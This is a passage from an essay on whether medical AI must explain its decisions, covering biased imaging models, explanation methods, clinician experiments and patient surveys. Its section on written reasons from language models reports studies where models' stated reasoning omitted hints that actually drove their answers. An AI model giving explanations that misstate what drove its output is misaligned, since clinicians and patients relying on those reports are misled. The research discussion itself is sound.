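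In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues documented a real difference of this kind in neural networks they had trained on large collections of chest X-rays. The networks wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, a mistake that can leave ill people untreated. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that recent models still missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and that the rates were even higher for some combined groups, such as Black women. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, warns that medical AI could widen existing health inequalities for this reason, even though many people hope it will reduce them.

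An accurate system may also rely on something irrelevant. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, so photographs of melanomas tend to include ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a skin cancer network on 107 harmless moles, and it wrongly flagged 17. When the same moles had ink marks beside them, it flagged 58. The network's earlier results could have been excellent and honestly reported, as long as ink appeared in the same places in the test photographs as in the training photographs. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in language models. Every model they tested did worse when they changed details of their cases that specialists agreed should not affect the advice.

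Moving a system to another hospital can have the same effect, as it did for the Mount Sinai model that had learned to recognise X-ray machines. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its maker, Epic, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays. It was a form of logistic regression whose details Epic kept secret, so simple types of model can fail in this way too.

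Researchers found all these problems by testing, without having to follow a network's calculations. Winkler and colleagues used pen markings, and the Michigan researchers used their own hospital's records. Hospitals considering a black box can run similar tests on their own past patients' data and report the errors for each group separately. However, testing has limits, because someone has to suspect a problem, such as the ink, before they can test for it.

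Any test on the hospital's records would also have missed the asthma mistake, since patients with asthma really had been less likely to die. A trial that followed the network's advice might have exposed it, but only by sending some of those patients home. Doctors noticed it without putting patients at risk because they could see what a readable model had learned and knew enough medicine to recognize the mistake.

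## Can explanation methods give patients real reasons?

A hospital that can't interpret its model directly has to rely on methods that explain it from outside. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose system marks a spot on a lung scan, gives an 87 per cent probability of cancer, and colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, the radiologist realises she can say what the system concluded but not why.

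### How the methods work

Software can make a heat map, or saliency map, of a scan by calculating how much the network's output would change if each point in the scan became slightly lighter or darker, and then colouring the points with the largest effect. If the colour covers a label in the corner of the scan, the radiologist knows something is wrong. If it covers the tumour, she still can't tell whether the network is reacting to the tumour's size, its edges or a smudge on top of it.

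Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 evaluation in which they did worse than clinicians. The gap between clinicians and Grad-CAM, a popular method, was largest for abnormalities that were small, numerous or complicated in shape.

Other methods suit records of test results and facts about the patient. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights show roughly which facts affect the output for patients very like this one, but the sum may be badly wrong for others.

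SHAP's arithmetic is easiest to follow with only three facts. Suppose a second system uses the lung cancer patient's lung function, age and tumour size to estimate her risk of dying within a year of surgery. The average risk is 0.10 and hers is 0.30:

0.10 + 0.15 (lung function) + 0.08 (age) − 0.03 (tumour size) = 0.30

To get these figures, SHAP adds the facts about her one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes. Adding her lung function first raises the system's estimate by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding it when the system already has her age raises the estimate by 0.20, from 0.13 to 0.33. The average increase is 0.15. Age adds 0.03 if it comes before lung function and 0.13 if it comes after, which averages 0.08. Tumour size lowers the estimate by 0.03 in any order.

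The 0.15 is therefore easy to misread as the amount by which her risk would fall without her poor breathing test. That amount is 0.20, because the system would put her at 0.10 given only her age and tumour size.

Even when read correctly, the figures show only what moved the estimate, not why weak lungs make surgery dangerous or whether the system is right that they do. Applied to the pneumonia network, SHAP might have correctly shown that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk, but a doctor would still have had to notice that this was absurd.

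The figures also don't show why a risk of 0.30 should be enough to rule out surgery. To justify that to her, the surgeon has to add what he knows about lungs and find out whether she would accept the risk.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by a decision need justifications as well as explanations. They accept that technical explanations may suit tasks with a correct answer, such as reading medical images, but not decisions that rest on disputed values. For a system that an Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers, they drafted a sheet of arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone. A hospital could write a similar sheet about its cutoff for surgery without needing to understand the network.

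A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, for example, "If your lung function had been 20 per cent higher, the system would have advised surgery." Software searches for small changes to the patient's record that reverse the output. Engineers can then confirm the explanation by running the black box on the altered record, so the explanation, unlike one from LIME, doesn't depend on an approximation of the system.

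But there are usually many such statements. The advice might also change if she were six years younger or her tumour were two millimetres smaller, and the hospital could give her whichever explanation embarrassed it least. The statement also concerns a number in her record rather than her body. If she exercises for a month, her weight and heart rate may change along with her lung function, and the system may respond to those changes too.

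With an interpretable model, the rules explained to the patient are the same rules used to decide her case, though the model is sometimes less accurate than a black-box one. Someone still has to justify those rules. Like "+0.15 for lung function", "two points for weak lungs" is not a medical reason until a doctor explains how weak lungs affect people after surgery.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

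Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". The factors an explanation lists may have had nothing to do with how the black box reached its output. Two almost identical scans can also receive very different explanations, and even experts may be unable to say why. After a mistake, an investigator who trusts the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place.

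Babic and colleagues would rather regulators ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Like London, they compare medical AI to drugs, but they stress that many physicians prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials. They make an exception for rationing. If a system used predicted kidney damage to decide who got one of a few dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because fairness calls for rules that people can see in advance.

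The lung cancer case is hard to place on either side of this line, because 0.82 alone doesn't show whether the hospital set its cutoff to protect patients or to save time in its operating theatres.

A second paper from 2021, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, is just as critical. One of its points, according to Hatherley and colleagues, is that an explanation isn't a justification. But even a perfectly accurate explanation isn't a justification, so this isn't a fault specific to post-hoc methods.

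Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the model itself, so nobody would need the black box. This shows that post-hoc explanations leave something out, but a summary can be incomplete and still be true. A discharge letter, for example, omits most of what happened in hospital. But the doctor who writes the letter knows what she has omitted, whereas nobody may know what is missing from a post-hoc explanation. In a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

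Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what drove the output. They cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the data changed. They also cite a 2024 study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. With heat maps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box's output alone, and they were better at telling when to overrule it. They suggest that doctors combine such explanations with information about who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias, and where the system tends to fail.

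All this is a good reason to give radiologists heat maps, but a weaker reason to think that patients get what premise 2 says they do. An example in one of the paper's footnotes shows why. A manager turns down a colleague's plan and says there is no money for it, when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but he would still refuse if the money appeared. Similarly, a patient given an unfaithful explanation may fix whatever problem it identifies and still be refused.

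Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) criticise these methods from a legal standpoint in *The Case Against Explainability*. They argue that reasons in law serve four purposes: they improve decisions, help people challenge them, respect everyone involved as an autonomous agent, and strengthen the authority of whoever decides. The third purpose is close to premise 2, and they explicitly connect it with dignity. But much of the value of reasons comes from the fact that people decide more carefully when they know they will have to defend their decisions. A network does the same calculation whether or not another program explains it later. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for the people affected serve only the fourth purpose, making decisions easier to accept without improving them.

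Explanations can still be useful. If engineers have confirmed a counterfactual on the black box, a patient can learn from it which test to repeat, and this helps her challenge the decision. A duty to explain may also make hospital managers more careful about which system they buy. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right to worry about explanations whose only effect is to stop patients from complaining.

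### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

If explanations work as intended, clinicians who see them should be more likely to reject a wrong output. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

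Each clinician first saw two cases without AI. On these, average accuracy was 73.0 per cent. Six more cases came with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations as well. The table gives the change from 73.0 per cent, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
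|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by about 2.3 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

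The *JAMA* experiment gives no evidence that explanations did harm, though its result is sometimes made to sound worse than it was. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions the fall of 9.1 points in a passage about how transparency can backfire, but the fall was slightly larger without explanations. A coloured patch on an X-ray doesn't show clinicians that the model is biased. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that part of the problem is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

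Results since then have been mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy, averaged over sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9 per cent with a system's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

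How much an explanation helps seems to depend on its type and on who reads it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with explanations based on typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. In a 2023 study, less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experts saw no significant benefit. The clinicians who most need help may therefore also be the least able to tell when an explanation is misleading.

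Reviews of the research don't settle whether explanation methods can give patients real reasons. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. They excluded 90 other papers because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation. In several of the 51 studies, clinicians seemed to benefit from seeing similar past cases or from explanations in terms of medical concepts. Heat maps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. In one study, such attributions did not significantly improve the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons.

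*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitude to AI and whether its advice was correct had more consistent effects than explanations did. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports that clinicians in some studies relied too much on AI, particularly when they found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

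*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) suggests what clinicians might find more useful. It describes a system that estimated babies' risk of cerebral palsy from videos of their movements. The developers first showed clinicians its predictions without any explanation, to see what they would ask for. The clinicians wanted something to compare with their own judgement, though the developers had expected questions about the model's inner workings. The developers therefore gave a separate risk for each five-second section of the video, so that a clinician could watch the suspicious sections again and decide whether she agreed.

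The explanation directs the clinician to evidence she can assess herself, though she still can't tell why the system rated that section of the video as risky. If she sees a worrying movement, she can describe it to the parents and so give them a reason of her own, as Chan's co-pilot rule requires. If she sees nothing wrong, she can tell them only which section the system rated as risky.

### Written reasons from language models

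A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which makes it seem much less opaque than a heat map. Many models also write out steps before answering, which developers call chain of thought. The model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so these steps can affect the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But the model is still a very large network, and its weights can lead it to an answer for reasons that never appear in the steps.

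What the user sees may be even further from the calculation. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that companies may hide the reasoning steps or show a summary written by a smaller model.

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing something in the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues changed facts in medical questions to see how much each one affected the answer, and compared this with the facts that the models cited in their explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

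The AI company Anthropic ran a broader test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor thought a particular answer was correct. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In a hospital, the hint might be a line in a referral letter saying that the tumour looks inoperable. The model could base its answer on that line but write an explanation that cites only lung function.

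Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, and the newer ones may do better or worse. According to Lack and colleagues, it is still contentious whether a model's written steps match the process that produces its answer.

A model's stated reasons can also be wrong when its answer is right. In a 2024 study of medical image questions, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images chose the right answer about as often as physicians did, but its rationale was flawed in more than a third of the cases it got right. Checking only its answers would have missed these flaws.

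Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. They worry that fluent reasons make a system look like an expert with a mind of its own, and that an explanation can increase trust even if its content is random. This advice is sensible for a patient using a chatbot on her own, but too strict for a surgeon who can check what the model writes. If the model writes that a patient's lungs are too weak for surgery, and her breathing test and the evidence on such operations support this, the surgeon has a justification, much as he would with Justifiable AI.

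The surgeon would still not know whether lung function drove the recommendation. To test this, he could change her breathing test result to normal in a copy of her record and ask the model again several times, since its answers can vary by chance. If it kept advising against surgery but now cited her age, she would have good reason to doubt the original explanation. Fluent rationales therefore don't refute premise 3, although they may give doctors useful claims to check.

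Mechanistic interpretability might eventually give patients real reasons. Researchers in this field try to work out what the parts of a network do, rather than asking it for reasons or imitating its outputs. Hatherley and colleagues call this work promising. If it let a hospital trace an output such as 0.82 back to something a doctor could recognise, the system would no longer be a black box in the sense that matters here.

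### Do patients understand what they are given?

Much less is known about patients than about clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues describe the closest test, in which 118 non-experts understood counterfactual explanations better than the other kinds. This fits how people ordinarily explain bad news to each other, by saying what would have had to be different. But volunteers in a study aren't frightened and don't have to make decisions about their own treatment.

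Other, indirect evidence comes from Ankolekar, who reports that between 22 and 58 per cent of people in the EU have difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need, and that older and poorer people have more difficulty. Education only partly helps, since many highly educated people struggle with medical statistics. More technical detail may make things worse, because patients who feel overwhelmed tend to leave the decision to the doctor.

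The SHAP breakdown would probably confuse many patients. She could easily take "+0.15 for lung function" to mean that her lungs were 15 per cent below normal, or that they accounted for 15 per cent of the decision. It would be clearer to tell her that the system predicts about 30 out of 100 patients like her will die within a year of surgery, compared with 10 out of 100 patients overall. This is easier to follow partly because it doesn't explain why her risk is higher than average.

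Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Staff could then check whether patients can answer questions about this after the appointment. This is a better standard than whether the hospital provided an explanation, and it would be fairly easy to apply. But it tests only whether patients understood the explanation, not whether the explanation was true. The lung cancer patient could correctly repeat her surgeon's explanation that she was refused surgery because of her breathing test, even if her score came from something else.

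## What do patients say when asked?

If respect for patients' dignity requires giving them reasons, we would expect patients to mind when they get none. Researchers have tested how people feel when a machine makes decisions about them and asked people to choose between accuracy and explanation. Most participants were members of the public imagining themselves as patients, but the largest survey was of people in hospitals.

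### A person or an app

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing dignity itself in *Medical AI and human dignity*. They asked 478 North Americans to imagine being the patient in short scenarios. In one, the patient has trouble reading, and either "a human healthcare professional" or "an AI healthcare app" scans her eyes, completes a checklist of symptoms and decides whether she has a serious eye disease. Other scenarios concerned an anxiety disorder, skin cancer, a kidney for transplant and a scarce ventilator. The researchers varied who decided and whether the outcome was good or bad. They counted a diagnosis as a good outcome because it explains the patient's symptoms.

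Each participant completed two or three scenarios, 1,191 in all. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the professional or app had treated them, including whether it had treated them with dignity. They also rated dehumanisation, for example whether it had treated them like an object. The average ratings were:

| | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Dehumanisation: human | Dehumanisation: AI |
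|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis made | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

In the diagnosis scenarios, participants felt that a human treated them more respectfully than an AI, whatever the result. When the decision was about allocating a kidney or a ventilator, the outcome mattered more than who decided. Getting one raised the rating for respect by about half a point, while the smaller differences between human and AI could be due to chance. Refusing the lung cancer patient an operation is more like refusing a ventilator than making a diagnosis, so she might resent a surgeon's own refusal almost as much as the system's.

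Participants rated the AI as more dehumanising than the human in all four situations. Even those given a kidney or ventilator by an AI felt more dehumanised (3.31) than those refused one by a human (3.01). But 3 is the middle of the scale, so on average they only slightly agreed that the AI had dehumanised them.

These results do not test premise 2, because the researchers varied who decided, not whether anyone gave reasons. In the eye scenario, the human explains no more than the app does, so the human's better ratings can't come from a better explanation, although participants may have assumed they could ask a person for one. In participants' own comments, the lack of an explanation made up only 2 per cent of the themes the researchers identified, while complaints that the wrong person or thing was deciding made up 10 per cent. Some complaints were about human decision-makers, including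 one from a participant who felt "treated as a number in an equation".

People may care about reasons more than the 2 per cent suggests, since nothing in the scenarios drew attention to reasons. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same refusal to four groups of people, varying whether it came from a surgeon or a system and whether a reason was given. If the reason made little difference to how respected the participants felt, defenders of premise 2 could no longer appeal to patients' feelings.

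People may mind a machine's inflexibility more than its lack of reasons. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using scenarios that included the diagnosis of a stroke. Participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and was largely incapable of morally complex judgements. They wanted negotiability, the researchers' term for being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. The readable scorecard for lung surgery would disappoint them too, because a patient can see exactly why she scored four points but can't argue that the cutoff shouldn't apply to her.

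### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert witnesses over several days and then vote on a question of policy. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two such juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 jurors, who met for five days and chose between three systems:

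- System A was less accurate than human experts but came with a full explanation.
- System B was as accurate as experts, and people could know which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was more accurate than experts but came with no explanation.

The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
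| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, 86 and 92 per cent of jurors chose the most accurate system, although it gave no explanation. They thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. In the other two cases, jurors put more weight on explanations, partly because these could help people do better next time.

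By that reasoning, the lung cancer patient has more in common with the rejected job applicant than with the person who gets a kidney. She has received bad news, and she might learn from an explanation that she should exercise or repeat her breathing test. The jurors mostly considered what a patient needs to know when treatment is going ahead. They also expected a doctor to tell patients about the kidney decision and answer their questions, which the surgeon in her case can't do.

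The jurors may have judged medicine differently from the other cases partly because of the evidence they heard. For the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while for the others they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The organisers had also chosen the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems.

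Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar result in seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5. Participants cared more about this when a decision had serious consequences or concerned something scarce. An earlier study in the series found no significant difference between systems that decide and systems that only recommend, although explanation is often thought to matter more when a machine decides.

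Nussberger and colleagues then gave people a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people chose a point on the accuracy side, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. Wanting an explanation is consistent with favouring accuracy when the two conflict, although the researchers call these attitudes "capricious".

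The slider is a poor guide to what hospitals should do, because a system that explains every decision is useless if every decision is wrong. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes. Of the five uses they tested with the slider, only vaccine allocation was clearly medical.

Danes appeared to care more about having a doctor responsible for the final decision, and about explanation, than about how well a system performed. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) gave 1,027 adults 12 choices each. Every choice offered three imaginary hospital systems, which differed in six features, and the option of rejecting all three. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each feature influenced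 people's choices. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total weight, explanation for 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination for 14.8 per cent, and performance for 6.6 per cent.

The researchers also estimated how many points each version of a feature added to a system's appeal or took away. An explanation as good as a doctor's added 1.11, while having none subtracted 0.84. Performing significantly better than a doctor added 0.27, while performing only as well as one subtracted 0.32. Leaving the other features aside, two systems would compare like this:

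explained, as good as a doctor: 1.11 − 0.32 = 0.79

unexplained, significantly better: −0.84 + 0.27 = −0.57

The average Dane would therefore choose the explained system, but Danes wanted a responsible doctor even more than an explanation. Making a doctor responsible added 1.90 points, and making the system responsible subtracted 1.90. If a doctor is responsible for the black box's decisions but the explained system is responsible for its own, the black box scores 1.33 and the explained system −1.11. The survey didn't specify what responsibility involves, so some Danes might have been satisfied with a doctor who signs whatever the system recommends.

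The Danish and British results conflict less than they seem to. Every system in the Danish study was at least as good as a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse ones would probably have made performance matter more. The only fully explained system offered to the British jurors was worse than human experts. Perhaps people first want a system to be as good as a doctor, and beyond that care more about explanation than about further accuracy.

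This can only be part of the reason, because system B offered the jurors expert accuracy with a partial explanation and won only seven of their 72 votes in the medical cases. The jurors may have thought a list of factors explained little. They had also heard from the kidney patient and the stroke support worker, while the Danes read phrases such as "somewhat better" on a screen.

### Answers from hospital patients and newer experiments

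*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked to choose between two kinds of AI, 70.2 per cent of those who answered preferred one with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions they could understand, and 29.8 per cent preferred a more accurate one whose decisions they couldn't. The share choosing the explainable system ranged from 63 per cent in Asia to 81 per cent in South America.

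This is the best evidence that patients want explanations, but the question's wording favoured the explainable system. It described that system as highly accurate and didn't say how much more accurate the other one was. Patients told that the difference was one extra missed cancer in every 20 might answer differently from patients told it was one in 10,000. The sample also wasn't random, because patients picked up the forms in places such as waiting rooms. They did this in 2023, and 72 per cent said they knew little or nothing about AI.

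Busch and colleagues also asked patients who should make a diagnosis if doctors and AI were equally accurate. Most (72.9 per cent) wanted them to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 4.4 per cent wanted AI to decide alone, and 6.6 per cent wanted doctors to work without it. Most of these patients would apparently agree with the conclusion of the five-step argument, which forbids relying on AI alone but permits using it to assist doctors. Their reasons may differ from the argument's, however. For example, they may want someone to talk to.

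Patients also disagreed about which mistakes a system should avoid. Almost half (46.5 per cent) preferred one that rarely misses a diagnosis but often raises false alarms, while 36.3 per cent preferred the reverse. This supports McDougall's worry about building fixed value judgements into a system, because any single setting will go against what many patients want. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes one remedy, in which the doctor sees the probability of disease and considers the patient's wishes when deciding whether to investigate. Patients in focus groups at two American universities preferred versions of this to approaches that left the doctor out, even one that adjusted the system to each patient's attitude to risk.

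Skin patients gave explanation and accuracy more equal weight than the Danes did. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) reports a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6 per cent and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 per cent. Of those surveyed, 41.6 per cent said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions. Patients who had used AI before gave explainability 29.5 per cent and accuracy 16.0 per cent, so patients may still want explanations once they are familiar with AI.

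A recent American experiment again suggests that people want a minimum level of accuracy and then start to care about other things. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one that was as good as a general practitioner raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, and one that was better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points. The improvement from the general practitioner's level to better than a specialist therefore added 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points added by having a clinician present.

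Bracic and colleagues didn't include explanation among the features, so their experiment can't show how many of those points people would give up for an explanation. A rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies is also much less serious than lung cancer.

### Can patients be wrong about their dignity?

One participant in Formosa and colleagues' experiment felt treated with dignity "because I got a good result". If a hospital gave kidneys to patients who flattered the staff, those patients might feel very well treated, but the hospital would have wronged everyone else on the list. A patient may also feel insulted by a fair refusal that a kind doctor has explained carefully. The dignity of an infant such as Isaiah Haastrup matters as much as anyone's, but a survey can't measure how such a patient feels about a decision.

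Surveys are better evidence of what an action expresses. Whether it is rude to call a patient by her first name depends largely on how people in her society understand it. If nearly everyone thought an unexplained score was no ruder than an unexplained blood test, it would be hard to argue that a hospital shows contempt for a patient by giving her an unexplained score. A defender of premise 2 would then need a complaint that doesn't depend on what the score expresses, such as that the patient can't answer a case against her without knowing what it is.

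People can also be mistaken about what others owe them. An employer who treats a servant as inferior wrongs him, even if the servant grew up believing he was inferior and doesn't mind. It would be unconvincing to dismiss the British jurors this way, because they had heard from expert witnesses, discussed the options with each other, and given sensible reasons for wanting the more accurate system. Anyone who thinks they overlooked their own dignity should be able to point to what they missed.

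A better reply is that the jurors were choosing for other people. They voted on which system the National Health Service should use, and Premise 2 allows a patient to decline reasons only on her own behalf. The 31 who chose the unexplained stroke system therefore can't give up the other five's claim to reasons. Nearly 30 per cent of respondents in the hospital survey have a similar complaint, since they would lose the system they prefer if hospitals used only explainable ones.

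Nussberger and colleagues imagine healthcare providers letting each patient choose between a black box that is far more accurate than doctors and an interpretable system that is only slightly more accurate. A hospital could offer this choice to someone who needs a scan read, but not to each person waiting for a kidney, because the same system has to rank everyone who is waiting.

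## May greater accuracy justify deciding without an explanation?

Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people for a cancer that 200 of them have. It can read the scans with a black box or with an interpretable model, which doctors can understand and describe to patients. Both have a specificity of 90 per cent, so each wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 healthy people. But the black box has a sensitivity of 92 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the interpretable model.

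| | Black box | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 184 | 174 |
| Ill people missed | 16 | 26 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 980 | 980 |

If the hospital chooses the explainable system, all 10,000 people can learn why it flagged or cleared them, but ten more of them go home with an undetected cancer. If the delay in diagnosis kills three of the ten, they die so that everyone can have an explanation, which most of the healthy people will never ask for. Critics can therefore accept that dignity matters but reject premise 1's claim that a consequential medical decision must respect it.

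Explainable models are often about as accurate as black-box models on tables of data, but they can be less accurate on images. When they are, defenders of explanations can't simply appeal to dignity, because the ten people whose cancers the less accurate model misses have the same worth as everyone else.

### The case for putting accuracy first

The best-known version of this objection comes from London, who compared opaque systems to aspirin and lithium. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is firm assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risk.

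London also warns that a good explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This reasoning was easy to explain and sounded sensible, but trials eventually showed that it was wrong. Patients could have received a full explanation for an operation that was more drastic than necessary.

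He doesn't think a high score on old data is enough. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. In his view, the models that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia correctly predicted who was likely to die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use them to decide who could safely go home, which is a different question. That is a fair account of the problem, but somebody still has to notice that the questions differ, and doctors noticed in that case because one of the models was readable.

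### Is a good record a reason?

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in believing a system's results because a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can explain the results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives their example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, which a doctor may trust because the system is reliable.

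In Durán and Jongsma's sense, a system's reliability depends on its test results, on how people built and maintained it, and on whether experts accept that its inputs are good evidence for its outputs. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test but would still be unreliable in this sense, because experts don't think the shape of a face is evidence of criminality.

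This challenges premise 4, that under sole reliance there are no other reasons to give. If the lung cancer system has an excellent record, the surgeon has at least one reason to give the patient. But Buijsman points out that being justified in believing a system's output is different from being justified in using the system to make decisions about people. A doctor who secretly read a patient's diary might have excellent reason to believe what he learned about her drinking, but he would still have wronged her.

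Suppose the black box flags a woman at the screening clinic, and she asks, "Why me?" Answering that the system is right 92 per cent of the time would mislead her, because that figure is the share of ill people whom it flags. Only 184 of the 1,164 people it flags are ill, so her chance of having cancer is about 16 per cent. If it had cleared her, her chance would have been 16 in 8,836, or about 1 in 550.

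These figures give her good reason to have another test if the system flags her, and to go home fairly confident if it clears her. But they are the same for everyone with the same result, so they don't explain what about her led to it.

How much the lack of an explanation matters depends on what happens next. Sune Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) contrasts two views. On the Validation View, testing a system to the standards used for drugs and devices is enough to justify using its output. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs to know why the system produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient should make together, but accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a system on the basis of its accuracy alone. The woman flagged by the system can probably agree to another test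 without an explanation, and the doctor who carries it out will have his own reasons to give her.

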